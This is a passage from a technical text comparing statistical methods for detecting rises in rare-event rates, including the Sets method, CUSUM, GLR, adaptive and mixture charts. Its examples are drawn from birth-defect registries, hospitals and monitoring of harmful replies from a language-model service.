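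In 1990, Sitter and colleagues proposed a different modification, which treats each Sets signal as a provisional flag and raises an alarm only when two flags occur with fewer than a set number of events between them. Requiring a second flag screens out isolated chance runs, so the user can look for shorter runs, which a single long gap is less likely to interrupt. Woodall reports that the favorable published run lengths did not allow for an implicit head start, and that in steady state the modified version was no better than the original Sets method at detecting a rise that begins some time after monitoring starts.

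The original method also has a slight head start, because monitoring begins as though an event had just happened. With n = 15, this affects only one gap in fifteen and hardly matters.

### The dispute over which method is faster

Chen (1987) defended the Sets method with simulations in *The relative efficiency of the sets and the cusum techniques*. The simulations compared it with a CUSUM updated once a month, using the settings then recommended for monthly monitoring of birth defects. Chen adjusted the Sets method to have the same average interval between false alarms as the CUSUM. The Sets method was more efficient when a registry expected no more than five cases of the defect a year, and the monthly CUSUM was more efficient above that number.

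Chen also found that updating the CUSUM less often could reverse this result for the rarest defects. The CUSUM's disadvantage with monthly updates is therefore more likely to come from rounding than from waiting for the end of the month, since a longer interval means a longer wait. At five cases a year, or 0.42 a month, a CUSUM for detecting a doubling should subtract about 0.6 cases each month. If the user rounds this up to 1, a month with one case leaves the score unchanged, and only two or more cases in the same month can raise it. With quarterly updates, the right amount is about 1.8, and rounding it to 2 has little effect.

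In 1987, Barbujani reviewed methods for monitoring malformations and named two disadvantages of the CUSUM: it assumed a constant birth rate, and grouping the births caused delay. Woodall replied that both objections apply only to the Poisson CUSUM. A geometric or Bernoulli CUSUM counts births instead of months, so a change in the birth rate does not affect it, and it does not need to wait for a group of births to accumulate. Neither of these charts was available in 1987.

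Sego and colleagues compared the Bernoulli CUSUM with the Sets method and two modifications of it, which the earlier papers had not done. They chose the settings by a minimax criterion, which makes the worst case as good as possible, and measured detection speed in steady state. The Bernoulli CUSUM was faster in all but "a very few instances" across many cases, and they recommended it for monitoring small incidence rates.

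Exceptions do not contradict Moustakides's theorem, which concerns Lorden's worst-case delay, not the steady-state average. They are most likely among designs that tolerate frequent false alarms. The next table gives steady-state delays for a doubling of the adverse event rate that begins at an arbitrary moment. The Sets figures are direct calculations with near-best settings, and the CUSUM figures are Bourke's.

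| Events between false alarms | Sets settings (n, and T in replies) | Events to detect a doubling, Sets | Events to detect a doubling, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4, and 7,500 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 8, and 10,100 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 15, and 11,400 | 38.5 | 23.0 |

With a false alarm every 25 events, the two methods perform almost equally well. The Sets method then needs only a short run of short gaps to signal, so a long gap that interrupts the run usually discards little evidence. As false alarms become rarer, the required run lengthens and is less likely to be completed without interruption. Registries had every reason to accept frequent false alarms, because a registry with five cases a year that allowed 1,000 cases between false alarms would expect one every 200 years. The choice of method hardly matters when false alarms are frequent, which helps to explain why the Sets method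 seemed competitive for so long.

The two methods can be compared by the probability of a successful detection as well as by averages. Arnkelsdóttir derived this probability for the Sets method, among other measures, and a detection is successful if the alarm comes soon enough after the change to be useful. In the running example, the Sets method detects a doubling within 260,000 replies about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the CUSUM, because a few ill-timed long gaps can delay an alarm for weeks on a low-traffic service.

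### Wrong baselines and bursts

The coarseness of the Sets method helps when the assumed baseline is wrong. Underestimating the baseline makes T too long in the Sets method and k and h too large in the CUSUM, but it harms the Sets method less.

| Estimated baseline, per 100,000 (true rate 10) | Events between false alarms, Sets | Events between false alarms, CUSUM | Replies to detect a rise to 20, Sets | Replies to detect a rise to 20, CUSUM |
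|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 120 | 125,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 (correct) | 1,010 | 1,000 | 198,000 | 120,000 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 7,400 | 346,000 | 190,000 |

The delays here start from an empty tally or a score of zero. A 20% underestimate makes false alarms four times as frequent with the Sets method and eight times as frequent with the CUSUM.

This advantage is real but not decisive, because a CUSUM user can get the same protection by raising the alarm limit. The suggested increase for a baseline estimated from 100 events is 36%. With that limit and the same 20% underestimate, the CUSUM would run for about 280 events between false alarms, slightly longer than the Sets method. If the baseline were correct, the CUSUM would detect a doubling of the event rate in about 165,000 replies, still sooner than the Sets method's 198,000, and would raise false alarms several times less often.

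A better argument for the Sets method is that it is less likely to signal after a single burst of events. Suppose one user provokes twelve harmful replies in a single sitting. The eleven tiny gaps between them push the CUSUM over its limit whatever its score was before. The Sets method ignores how tiny the gaps are and counts them as eleven short gaps, so it signals only if at least four short gaps in a row came just before, which happens about one time in five.

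The same holds when the gaps vary more than the exponential distribution allows. If they follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.6, the running example's CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 70 events. The Sets method with n = 15 gives one about every 300, though its average delay in detecting a doubled rate grows from 40 events to 50. With a milder shape of 0.8, the Sets method gives a false alarm about every 620 events. A user who has missed the bursts will get fewer false alarms from the Sets method. One who knows about them can do better by counting each conversation once or raising the CUSUM's limit.

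### When the simpler rule is good enough

The usual argument for the Sets method is that a person can run it by hand. This mattered more in 1978 than it does now, and it was never much of an advantage over the geometric CUSUM, which needs only a subtraction and an addition at each event. However, the Sets method's alarms are easy to explain to someone without statistical training. For example, an alarm can mean that the last eight cases all came closer together than they should have.

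Adjusting the Sets method for risk removes most of its simplicity. Grigg and Farewell (2004) adapted a refined Sets method to patients whose risks differ, and gave an example in which it had an advantage over the unadjusted method. The adapted method works for any distribution of risk and does not assume that changes in risk will be small. But a hospital that can calculate each patient's risk can also run a risk-adjusted CUSUM.

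The Sets method is still a reasonable choice for a small registry that sees a few cases a year, can investigate a false alarm about every 25 cases, and has only a rough idea of its baseline rate. Its average detection delay would be about half a case longer than the CUSUM's. The CUSUM is a better fit for an online service that logs every reply, because software can update either rule with no extra work and the operator wants false alarms to be rare. At 100,000 replies a day and 1,000 events between false alarms, the Sets method would take an average of 1.9 days to detect a doubling of the event rate, compared with 1.2 days for the CUSUM.

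## Monitoring each case or counts per period

Both the Sets method and the Bernoulli CUSUM require the position of each event in the sequence of trials. Many organisations have only totals, such as three harmful replies out of 20,000 in a day. The Poisson CUSUM uses these totals, and Lucas's 1985 study remains the usual source for its design.

### From a count to a score

Let m0 be the average count per period at the baseline rate and m1 the average at the elevated rate. The Poisson probability of seeing x events when the average is m is e^(−m) m^x / x!. Dividing the probability at m1 by the probability at m0 cancels the factorial, and the logarithm of what remains is

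x · ln(m1/m0) − (m1 − m0).

Dividing by ln(m1/m0) makes each event worth one point, so the score becomes

S = max(0, S + x − k), with k = (m1 − m0) / (ln m1 − ln m0).

Suppose a service sends 20,000 replies a day. The daily count then averages 2 at the baseline rate of 10 events per 100,000 replies and 4 after the rate doubles. This makes k equal to 2/0.693, or 2.885 events a day. That is 14.4 events per 100,000 replies, the same break-even rate as in the Bernoulli chart, because both charts use the same likelihood ratio.

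For simplicity, k is rounded to 3, and the chart signals when the score reaches 6. Starting from a score of zero, daily counts of 5, 3, 6, 2 and 5 give scores of 2, 2, 5, 4 and 6, so the chart signals on the fifth day. No single day reached the seven events that a three-sigma p-chart would need to signal.

A Markov-chain calculation gives this chart 412 days between false alarms, or 8.2 million replies. Raising the limit to 7 gives 894 days. Because the counts are small, as described earlier, no whole-number limit comes closer than 412 to the running example's 500 days. With jumps this large, it matters whether a chart signals when the score reaches the limit or only when it exceeds it. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* documents an R function that follows Lucas's method, and notes that Lucas signals when the score reaches the limit. The function's examples subtract one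 step from Lucas's limit to reproduce his figures. A user who overlooked this in the daily chart would get 894 days instead of 412. A companion function, described in R Documentation's *Compute alarm thresholds and randomization constants of Poisson CUSUM control charts*, can match a target exactly by signalling only some of the time when the score equals the threshold.

A Poisson CUSUM is a better choice for counts than converting them into approximately normal scores and using a standard CUSUM. It is no harder to run, and the conversion can put the time between false alarms far from its target. Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, simulated one such conversion with a target of 500 periods between false alarms. In one design, an expected count of 0.96 gave about 212 periods and an expected count of 0.98 gave 635.

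### When the volume varies

If traffic grows by 44% while the rate per reply stays the same, the average daily count reaches 2.885 and the unrounded score stops falling. Any further growth pushes it steadily up to an alarm. The remedy is to recalculate the reference value for each period. When the elevated rate is c times the baseline,

k for the period = expected baseline count × (c − 1) / ln c.

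A day with 30,000 replies has an expected count of 3 and a k of 4.33, and a day with 8,000 has an expected count of 0.8 and a k of 1.15. Each event adds one point on either day because ln c is the same.

Rogerson and Yamada defined the rise differently, so they needed a further correction. They wanted to detect an increase of half a standard deviation, which multiplies an expected count of 0.1 by 2.6 but an expected count of 1 by only 1.5. An event is therefore stronger evidence of a rise on days when fewer events are expected. To account for this, they multiplied each day's contribution, x − k, by the ratio of the chart's overall limit to the limit that would suit that day's expected count.

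They tried the method on lower respiratory infections recorded at 14 Boston clinics, with a separate chart for each of 287 census tracts. They estimated expected counts from three years of data, allowing for the month, weekends and a long-term trend. In one tract with a baseline of 0.12 cases a day, four cases in six days were enough for an alarm because the score had been rising for months. Charts for 58 tracts signalled during 1999. Cases across the region had risen from 33.4 a day to 36.8, so many of these alarms may reflect one general increase. They also warn that if the model of expected counts is poor, the score tends to rise and the alarms reflect the model's errors more than changes in public health. A language-model service would have the same problem if its operator adjusted for traffic but not for a change in who was using it.

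### What grouping costs

A chart of counts cannot signal until a period ends. In *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, Zwetsloot, Mahmood and Woodall (2019) give this delay as the main reason to record the time of each event. They advise comparing charts by time to signal instead of run length.

In *The Effect of Aggregating Data When Monitoring a Poisson Process*, Schuh, Woodall and Camelio (2013) assumed that events follow a Poisson process and compared a CUSUM on the times between events with Poisson CUSUMs on counts over periods of different lengths. According to Bourke, they used the likelihood formula for the reference value and found the steady-state delays by simulation. They concluded that aggregation can do significant harm, and that in public health and safety the resulting delay in detection could lead to unnecessary injuries and deaths.

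The next table shows the size of this disadvantage in the running example, calculated directly. Every chart has a false alarm about once every 8 million replies, and the rise in the event rate begins at an arbitrary moment after long monitoring.

| Data | Settings | Replies to detect a doubling | Replies to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply | trial-by-trial CUSUM | 109,000 | 9,000 |
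| Daily counts (20,000 replies) | k = 3, limit 6 | 119,000 | 18,000 |
| Weekly counts (140,000 replies) | k = 20, limit 3 | 168,000 | 80,000 |
| 30-day counts (600,000 replies) | alarm at 72 events | 420,000 | 310,000 |

The first figure for a doubling is interpolated from Bourke's tables, and the rest are calculated directly and rounded. The last row uses a plain limit on the count because the CUSUM's reference value, 86.6, would by itself make false alarms far too rare.

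Grouping cases by period adds roughly half a period to the detection delay, whatever the size of the rise. The trial-by-trial chart takes five and a half days to detect a doubling, so the half day added by daily counts means only about 9% more replies. For a tenfold rise, the same half day doubles the delay. Monthly counts take nearly four times as long as the trial-by-trial chart to detect a doubling, and about 35 times as long to detect a tenfold rise.

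Daily counts delay detection mainly because the operator has to wait for the day to end. If the full log arrives only once a day, even a trial-by-trial chart signals half a day later on average, which brings its delay in detecting a doubling of the rate to about 119,000 replies. Knowing the order of events within the day then hardly shortens the delay.

Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a grouped CUSUM was slower than their ungrouped one but still outperformed the p-chart. In the running example, a daily p-chart that signals at eight events has a false alarm every 912 days, close to the 894 days of the daily CUSUM with a limit of 7. If the rate doubles at the start of a day, the p-chart takes 19.6 days on average to signal and the CUSUM takes 7.2. Both charts use the same daily totals, so an organisation that cannot get more detailed data can still detect an increase much sooner by accumulating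 those totals in a CUSUM.

Long periods are nevertheless common. Schuh and Canham-Chervak (2014), in *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring*, describe charts of injuries among active-duty US soldiers that plotted one point per quarter. Injuries at Fort Bragg exceeded the upper limit in the first quarter of 2012, as part of an Army-wide rise whose specific cause could not be identified. A quarterly total is of little help to an investigator because it does not show whether the rise began in January or March. Schuh and Canham-Chervak recommend monthly counts, or times between events if near-real-time data become available. Shorter periods also make the chart quicker to set up, since collecting 24 baseline points takes two years with monthly counts and six years with quarterly counts.

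### p-charts, gap charts and moving averages

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is the other common way to accumulate evidence. After each trial, it becomes

new average = λx + (1 − λ) × old average,

where x is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the memory. With λ = 0.01, the latest trial has a weight of 1%, and a trial 100 places earlier has about 0.4%. The chart signals when the average crosses a limit. *Poisson EWMA Control Charts* (1998) introduced a version for counts. An EWMA is easier to read than a CUSUM because it estimates the current event rate.

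Neuburger and colleagues also included the EWMA in their comparison of hospital charts with matched false-alarm rates. The next table gives the average detection delays, measured in number of patients. A dash means that the chart, as set up, could not detect a change in that direction.

| Change in rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM | Gap chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 | – |
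| 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 | – |
| 10% to 15% | 400 | 400 | 330 | – |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 170 | 70 | – |
| 50% to 75% | 100 | 160 | 50 | – |
| 1% to 0.5% | – | – | 1,500 | 2,400 |

They conclude that the CUSUM is quicker for absolute increases of less than 10 percentage points and that the p-chart and EWMA also do well for larger increases. The CUSUM was still the fastest in every row, including those above 10 points.

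The lowest baseline in the study was 1%, a hundred times the rate in the running example. For rare events, the ratio of the new rate to the old one is a better guide than the absolute change, because any plausible increase is far below 10 percentage points. Even a tenfold rise from 10 per 100,000 adds only 0.09 percentage points. At low rates, run lengths counted in events barely depend on the baseline, so the 1% results can be converted to the running example by multiplying every length by 100. A false alarm every 14,400 patients becomes one every 1.44 million replies. The delay in detecting a doubling of the rate becomes 75,000 replies for the CUSUM, 99,000 for the EWMA and 100,000 for a p-chart with batches of 20,000. The diffusion approximation gives 76,000 for the CUSUM at that false-alarm rate, so the conversion looks sound.

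The settings need converting too. Neuburger and colleagues used λ = 0.01 and, at the 1% baseline, a limit 4.3 standard deviations above it. At a baseline of 10 per 100,000, the same settings would put the limit at about 0.003. A single harmful reply raises the average to at least 0.01, so every one would set off an alarm. The equivalent weight at this baseline is λ = 0.0001, which gives the average a memory of about 10,000 replies.

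Their EWMA might also have done better with more tuning. They designed the CUSUM to detect a doubling of the odds, which is almost exactly the change in the first row, but kept λ at 0.01 throughout. In their bowel-surgery example, changing λ to 0.005 moved the EWMA's alarm from month 12 to month 10, while the CUSUM's alarm came in month 9. So the evidence that the CUSUM beats a p-chart is stronger than the evidence that it is much better than a well-tuned EWMA.

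The gap chart fails to detect increases because of its usual sigma limits. Choosing a lower limit from the exponential distribution fixes this, but the chart is still too slow to be of much use. In the running example, a limit set for one false alarm in 825 events would make the chart signal whenever two harmful replies came within 12 replies of each other. If the rate of harmful replies doubled, such a pair would take about 2 million replies to appear. The gap chart is better suited to confirming an improvement, but even there the CUSUM designed for decreases was faster.

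### The case for counts

The trial-by-trial chart loses much of its advantage when data arrive late or in batches. If a detector processes each day's replies overnight, the operator has a complete count in the morning and loses little by charting that count instead of each reply. The same is true when the time of an event is uncertain. For example, a hospital may know that an infection began this week but not which of forty operations it followed.

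Reporting counts per period also protects privacy better than reporting each case. A company could give an auditor the daily numbers of replies and harmful replies without sharing timestamps that might be matched to individual users. But very small counts can still identify someone in a small clinic.

Counting over a whole day averages out the daily cycle, such as the evening rise in the earlier example, as long as the mix of daytime and evening traffic stays the same. It does not remove longer cycles. Injuries at Fort Bragg, for example, were lower in the fourth quarter of most years, which Schuh and Canham-Chervak suggest may be due to holidays and leave.

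Counts also make excess variation easier to notice. If events are independent, the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean, which is easy to check in a spreadsheet. The Army charts used a correction that widens the limits according to how much the rate varies from quarter to quarter. This reduces false alarms when events cluster, but it also slows detection.

Simplicity is a fair reason to chart counts per period, but it favours the p-chart more than the Poisson CUSUM. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* gives the p-chart five stars for graphical interpretation and one for run-length performance. It gives a CUSUM on grouped yes/no data two stars for interpretation and four for run-length performance. A team can show its managers the daily counts and use the CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm.

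### Choosing a period

Grouping adds about half a period to the delay, so a period no longer than one fifth of the trial-by-trial delay adds no more than about 10%. The delay used in this calculation should be the one for the rise that most needs a fast response, which is not always the rise used to set k. In the running example, the delay for a doubling is 109,000 replies. One fifth of that is about 22,000 replies, which takes a little over a day at 20,000 replies a day and about five hours at 100,000 a day. For a tenfold rise, one fifth of the delay is 1,800 replies, or about two hours at 20,000 a day.

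A period shorter than the interval between data deliveries has no benefit. A period that covers only part of a daily or weekly cycle needs a reference value that follows the cycle. If the operator cannot model the cycle, it is better to count over a full day and accept the extra delay, or to add a simple hourly limit on very large counts to the daily CUSUM. In the second case, the allowed false-alarm rate must cover both the hourly limit and the CUSUM.

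For a p-chart, the rule of thumb is instead at least five expected events per period, so that the three-sigma limits work roughly as intended. The running example would need 50,000 replies per period to meet it. A CUSUM does not need this minimum, which matters most where volumes are low. Neuburger and colleagues give the example of surgery for oesophageal and stomach cancer, which a typical English hospital performs on 25 to 30 patients a year, with mortality as low as 3%. The 200 patients per period that they suggest for a p-chart would take about seven or eight years to accumulate, so such a hospital should update its chart after every patient.

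## Detecting an increase of unknown size

Every chart so far requires the user to choose an elevated rate, p1, in advance, but few users know how large the next increase will be. A change in a model's safety filter might raise the rate of harmful replies by 50% or multiply it by ten.

### What a wrong guess costs

The next table shows how a wrong guess affects the detection delay. All three charts use Bourke's constants for 1,000 events between false alarms. The delays are steady-state averages, in replies, at the baseline of 10 per 100,000. The three delays for correct guesses are Bourke's, and the rest come from direct calculation with the same constants.

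| Chart designed for | Rate rises by half | Rate doubles | Rate rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rise of half | 306,000 | 126,000 | 12,000 |
| a doubling | 350,000 | 115,000 | 9,100 |
| a tenfold rise | 1.5 million | 410,000 | 5,500 |

The running example's chart performs fairly well when the size of the increase is unknown. It takes 14% longer than the best CUSUM to detect a 50% increase, and 65% longer to detect a tenfold increase. The chart designed for a tenfold increase does much worse when the actual increase is smaller, because its break-even gap is only 2,690 replies. After a doubling, events still arrive 5,000 replies apart on average, so the score tends to fall and the chart signals only when events happen to cluster. Overestimating the increase therefore delays detection far more than underestimating it.

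Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, derive an approximate formula for this loss. If the chart assumes a rise to c1 times the baseline and the true rise is to c times, the average evidence gained per 1/p0 trials is

c ln c1 − (c1 − 1).

This is largest when c1 equals c. For a true tenfold rise, a chart designed for a doubling gains 5.9 nats and a correctly designed one gains 14.0. If the two charts had equal limits, the formula would suggest that the chart designed for a doubling takes 2.4 times as long to signal, but the table shows 1.65 times. For a 50% rise, the formula suggests 2.7 times and the table shows 1.14. The results differ because the formula leaves out chance fluctuations, which push many scores over the limit when the average climb is slow, and because the charts in the table have different limits. Gomon and colleagues warn that their approximation is poor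 when the limit is low.

### Running several CUSUMs together

The simplest remedy is to run two charts on the same events, one for small rises and one for large ones, and to act when either signals. The pair raises more false alarms than either chart alone. Bourke simulated pairs in which each chart alone would average 1,000 events between false alarms. A chart for a 50% rise and a chart for a fivefold rise together averaged about 545. If their false alarms were unrelated, the figure would be close to 500, so the two charts seldom raise the same false alarm. Charts for threefold and fourfold rises share many more false alarms, and that pair averaged 790 events.

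To restore the joint interval between false alarms to 1,000 events, the user raises both limits. The joint interval is a little over half the individual one, so each chart needs its own interval of nearly 1,900 events. Bourke's published constants for 2,000 events are close enough. Measured in replies, they are k = 8,330 and h = 107,847 for a 50% rise, and k = 4,190 and h = 17,194 for a fivefold rise. Both limits are 10% to 12% higher than for 1,000 events. If Bourke's pattern holds at this longer interval, the pair would run for slightly more than 1,000 events between false alarms.

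The pair of charts then detects a 50% rise within 363,000 replies on average, a doubling within 146,000, and a tenfold rise within 6,600. These are upper bounds because each is the average for the faster chart alone, and the other chart sometimes signals first. The pair detects a tenfold rise about 2,500 replies sooner than the running example's single chart, or 36 minutes sooner at 100,000 replies a day.

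The limits need not be raised equally. A user who cares more about large increases can give the chart designed for them the larger share of the allowed false alarms. Bourke expects the added complexity to limit the use of double and triple charts, which is a fair concern on a factory floor but a weak one where software updates the charts.

### The generalized likelihood ratio chart

A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart estimates the size of the rise from the data. The ordinary CUSUM already searches for the most incriminating starting point. The GLR chart searches over starting points and elevated rates together. For rare events its statistic is

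R = max over starting points of [N ln ĉ − E(ĉ − 1)],

where N is the number of events since the starting point and E is the number expected at the baseline rate. The estimated rise, ĉ, is N/E, but the chart never lets it fall below 1 or exceed a chosen cap. The chart signals when R reaches its limit. Fixing the starting point and maximizing only over the rate gives the maximized sequential probability ratio test used in vaccine safety.

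Suppose a harmful reply comes after a gap of 15,000 replies, and four more follow after gaps of 2,000, 3,000, 2,500 and 2,500. The best starting point is always just before an event, because moving it earlier into a gap only adds harmless replies. The table works backwards from the latest event, with the rate capped at ten times the baseline.

| Events since the start | Replies since the start | Expected events | Estimated rise | N ln ĉ − E(ĉ − 1) |
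|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10 (capped) | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2,501 | 0.25 | 8 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 5,001 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.88 |
| 4 | 8,001 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 10,001 | 1.0 | 5 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 25,001 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.75 |

R is 4.05. The chart's best explanation is a fivefold rise that began just after the long gap.

In the first row, one event in one reply gives an estimated rate of 100%, which is 10,000 times the baseline. Without the cap, that row would score 8.21, and every harmful reply would outweigh all the evidence in the rest of the table. Huang (2011), in *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring a Proportion*, puts a constant upper bound on the estimate for a related reason, because the exact Bernoulli statistic is undefined when the estimated rate reaches 100%.

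The list of possible starting points grows with every event, so users search only a moving window of recent data. The window must be long enough to detect the smallest increase of interest. In the running example, a 50% increase takes over 300,000 replies to detect on average and sometimes much longer, so a window of a million replies would be sensible. At the baseline rate, it would contain about 100 harmful replies. The chart then needs about 100 short calculations after each harmful reply and none in between, because harmless replies can only lower R. The same search would take far more computation on a stream of continuous measurements, where every observation is a possible starting point.

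Huang's dissertation covers the charts that Huang, Reynolds and Wang published in 2012 for grouped data and in 2013 for single items. For grouped data, the GLR chart performed at least as well overall as the other widely used charts. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2012) report in *GLR Charts for Monitoring Multiple Proportions* that the comparison charts in the grouped-data paper included the p-chart, a single binomial CUSUM and a set of binomial CUSUMs tuned to different increases. For single items, Huang found that the GLR chart performed better overall than the competing charts, "especially for detecting small shifts". "Overall" means across a range of increases, so a CUSUM tuned to the exact increase that occurs can still perform better.

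Lee and colleagues give a rough idea of that loss of speed, though for items sorted into good, fair and bad and at much higher rates. At the baseline, 65% of items were good, 25% fair and 10% bad, with 280 items between false alarms. When the proportions changed exactly as the CUSUM assumed, it took 22 items to signal and the GLR chart took 33. When all three proportions moved in the opposite direction, the CUSUM took 1,081 items and the GLR chart 203. In another comparison, with only 0.6% of items fair or bad, the GLR chart was faster even for the change the CUSUM was designed to detect. This last result needs caution because they measured delays from start-up, and by Moustakides' theorem no chart can beat a correctly specified CUSUM in the worst case.

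Gomon and colleagues built a GLR chart for hip implant failures, where each patient contributes a risk that changes continuously. Their statistic has the same form, with E calculated from the patients' accumulated risks. The chart also estimates which patient the excess began with. They note that the estimated increase takes time to stabilize, so a CUSUM designed for the correct increase can signal sooner.

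Another approach changes the test used in the CUSUM. *New CUSUM Charts, the GLR Procedure and the Parabolic Mask* (2023) describes Abbas's "step CUSUM", which combines the usual likelihood-ratio test with a repeated significance test and performs well over a wide range of changes.

### Adaptive CUSUMs

An adaptive CUSUM keeps the simple running score but revises the assumed rise as events arrive. The idea comes from Lorden and Pollak in 2008. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, use it for pairs of event times, such as the failure times of two components on one circuit board. For a single stream of events, their update for detecting an increase becomes

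ĉ = max(1.05, (22.05 + N) / (21 + S)),

C = max(0, C + ln ĉ − (ĉ − 1) × Z).

Z is the latest gap divided by the average baseline gap. N is the number of earlier gaps since the score was last at zero, and S is the sum of those gaps, also divided by the average baseline gap. The estimate used to score the latest gap excludes that gap. Otherwise, a single short gap would increase the assumed rise in the event rate and then count as strong evidence for that rise.

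The plain estimate would be N/S, which is unstable when events are few. If the first gap after a reset is 100 replies, N/S is 100. An ordinary next gap of 10,000 replies would then change the score by ln 100 − 99, or about −94, and erase whatever had accumulated. The constants 22.05 and 21 prevent this by representing a prior belief that the rise is small, with about as much weight as 22 observed gaps. With them, the estimate after the same short gap is only 1.10. The floor of 1.05 keeps the chart set to detect a rise large enough to matter.

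The estimate responds slowly to a large jump. If the rate rises tenfold and gaps average 1,000 replies, the estimated rise is only 1.46 after ten gaps and 2.77 after fifty. The running example's chart would usually have signalled after nine events. A user concerned about large jumps needs a weaker prior. With constants of 2.1 and 2, the estimate after ten such gaps would be 4.0, but it would also vary more at the baseline rate.

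Parakulum and Li compared their adaptive chart with a Shewhart chart for paired exponential event times. The mean time to an event was 5 units for each component, and both charts had a false alarm about every 200 units. When both rates doubled, the adaptive chart signalled after 23 units and the Shewhart chart after 99. When both rose fivefold, the delays were 5.4 and 16 units. With Weibull times, which were more regular, the Shewhart chart detected the fivefold rise slightly faster, in 3.5 units against 4.4. A Shewhart chart uses only the latest observation, so it is a weak benchmark for small changes. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the adaptive chart would outperform a fixed CUSUM designed for a reasonable guess at the increase, or a pair of fixed CUSUMs.

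### Mixtures and guaranteed run lengths

A mixture chart calculates evidence for several possible rises and averages it. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which adds up the likelihood ratios from all starting points, suits this well. Updated at each event, it is

R = (1 + R) × c × e^(−(c − 1)Z),

where c is the assumed rise and the R on the right is the previous value. The user runs one such statistic for each rise and signals when their weighted average reaches a threshold A.

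Suppose a chart averages the statistics for c = 1.5, 2 and 10 with equal weights and signals at a threshold of 1,000. The statistics start from zero, and every gap is exactly 1,000 replies. After five gaps the three statistics are 16, 41 and 1,472, which average 510. After the sixth gap the average is about 2,030 and the chart signals. A chart using only c = 10 would have signalled at the fifth gap, and one using only c = 2 at the eleventh. In general, a component with a weight of one third has to reach three times the threshold to trigger a signal by itself, which requires at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of extra evidence.

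The false-alarm guarantee holds because the multiplier c × e^(−(c − 1)Z) has an average of 1 at the baseline rate. Each event therefore raises the expected value of R by 1, so the expected value of R at the alarm equals the expected number of events until the alarm. Since R is at least A at the alarm, the average run length is at least A events. The same argument applies when averaging over several sizes of increase.

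*E-detectors* (2022) generalizes this argument by defining an e-detector as a nonnegative process that, when nothing has changed, has an expected value at any stopping time no greater than the expected time elapsed. Raising an alarm when an e-detector reaches 1/α guarantees an in-control ARL of at least 1/α. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The exponential of an ordinary CUSUM's log-likelihood score is an e-detector because it never exceeds the matching Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The exponential of the adaptive CUSUM's score is one too, because the chart estimates ĉ only from earlier gaps.

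The definition also covers baselines other than a constant rate of p0. For a chart designed to detect increases, the average multiplier is below 1 whenever the true rate is below p0. The guarantee therefore holds even if the rate varies unpredictably, as long as the chance of an event never exceeds p0, whatever has happened before. It fails when harmful replies come in bursts, because the chance of another event just after one is then above p0. It also fails if the user underestimates the baseline.

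How much delay the guarantee costs depends on the chart. Consider a threshold of 1,000, counted in events, with an assumed doubling:

- For the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, the last event can at most double R + 1, so the true ARL lies between 1,000 and about 2,000 events.
- For the CUSUM, the diffusion approximation gives a true ARL of about 8,200 events. Detecting a doubling then takes about 177,000 replies from a score of zero, compared with 123,000 for a limit calculated to give 1,000 events.

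If the chart were updated at every reply, the threshold would have to be 10 million instead of 1,000 to guarantee 10 million replies between false alarms. A user with a trustworthy baseline should calculate or simulate the threshold and keep the guarantee as a backup.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the user chooses | Calculations per event | How to set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single CUSUM | one rise | 1 | tables or exact calculation |
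| Two or three CUSUMs | two or three rises | 2 or 3 | raised limits, checked by simulation |
| GLR | window and cap | about 100 | simulation |
| Adaptive CUSUM | prior and floor | 1, plus two running totals | simulation or guarantee |
| Shiryaev–Roberts mixture | several rises and their weights | 1 per rise | simulation or guarantee |

These methods differ little in computation when events are rare. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that each component of a mixture needs the same constant time and memory as a classic CUSUM, and even the GLR chart's search takes trivial computation at one event per 10,000 replies.

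The methods differ more in how easily a user can explain an alarm. A GLR alarm comes with a plain description, such as five harmful replies in 10,000 where we would expect one, and an estimate of when the increase began. With parallel CUSUMs, the chart that signals gives a rough idea of the size of the increase. An adaptive score is harder to check by hand because each event's weight depends on the gaps before it. A mixture's alarm does not indicate a particular size of increase unless the user also looks at the components.

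For most users with plenty of traffic, one CUSUM set to the smallest rise that matters is enough. A chart set for a 50% rise takes 12,000 replies to detect a tenfold rise, compared with 5,500 for a chart set for a tenfold rise. At 100,000 replies a day, the difference is about an hour and a half. The chart set for a tenfold rise would take twelve days longer to detect a 50% rise.

However, a second chart for large increases is worth its small drawback when each event is grave, such as a death after surgery. That loss of 6,500 replies means that about 12 events occur before the alarm instead of 5.5, and the pair of charts described above would reduce the 12 to fewer than seven.

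## Correcting for a detector that misclassifies

All the delays so far assume that someone has labelled every trial correctly. Nobody can read 100,000 replies a day, so the operator of a language model usually relies on an automatic detector, which misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. The chart then follows the rate of flags instead of the rate of events.

### From the event rate to the flagged rate

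Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of true events it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless trials it flags by mistake. Events make up a share p of all trials, so correct flags make up s × p. Harmless trials make up 1 − p, so mistaken flags make up f × (1 − p). The flagged rate is the sum:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the detector in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At the baseline event rate, each 100,000 replies produce 9 correct flags and 100 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is a real event. If the event rate doubles, correct flags rise to 18 but false flags stay at 100, so the total rises by only 8%, from 109 to 118.

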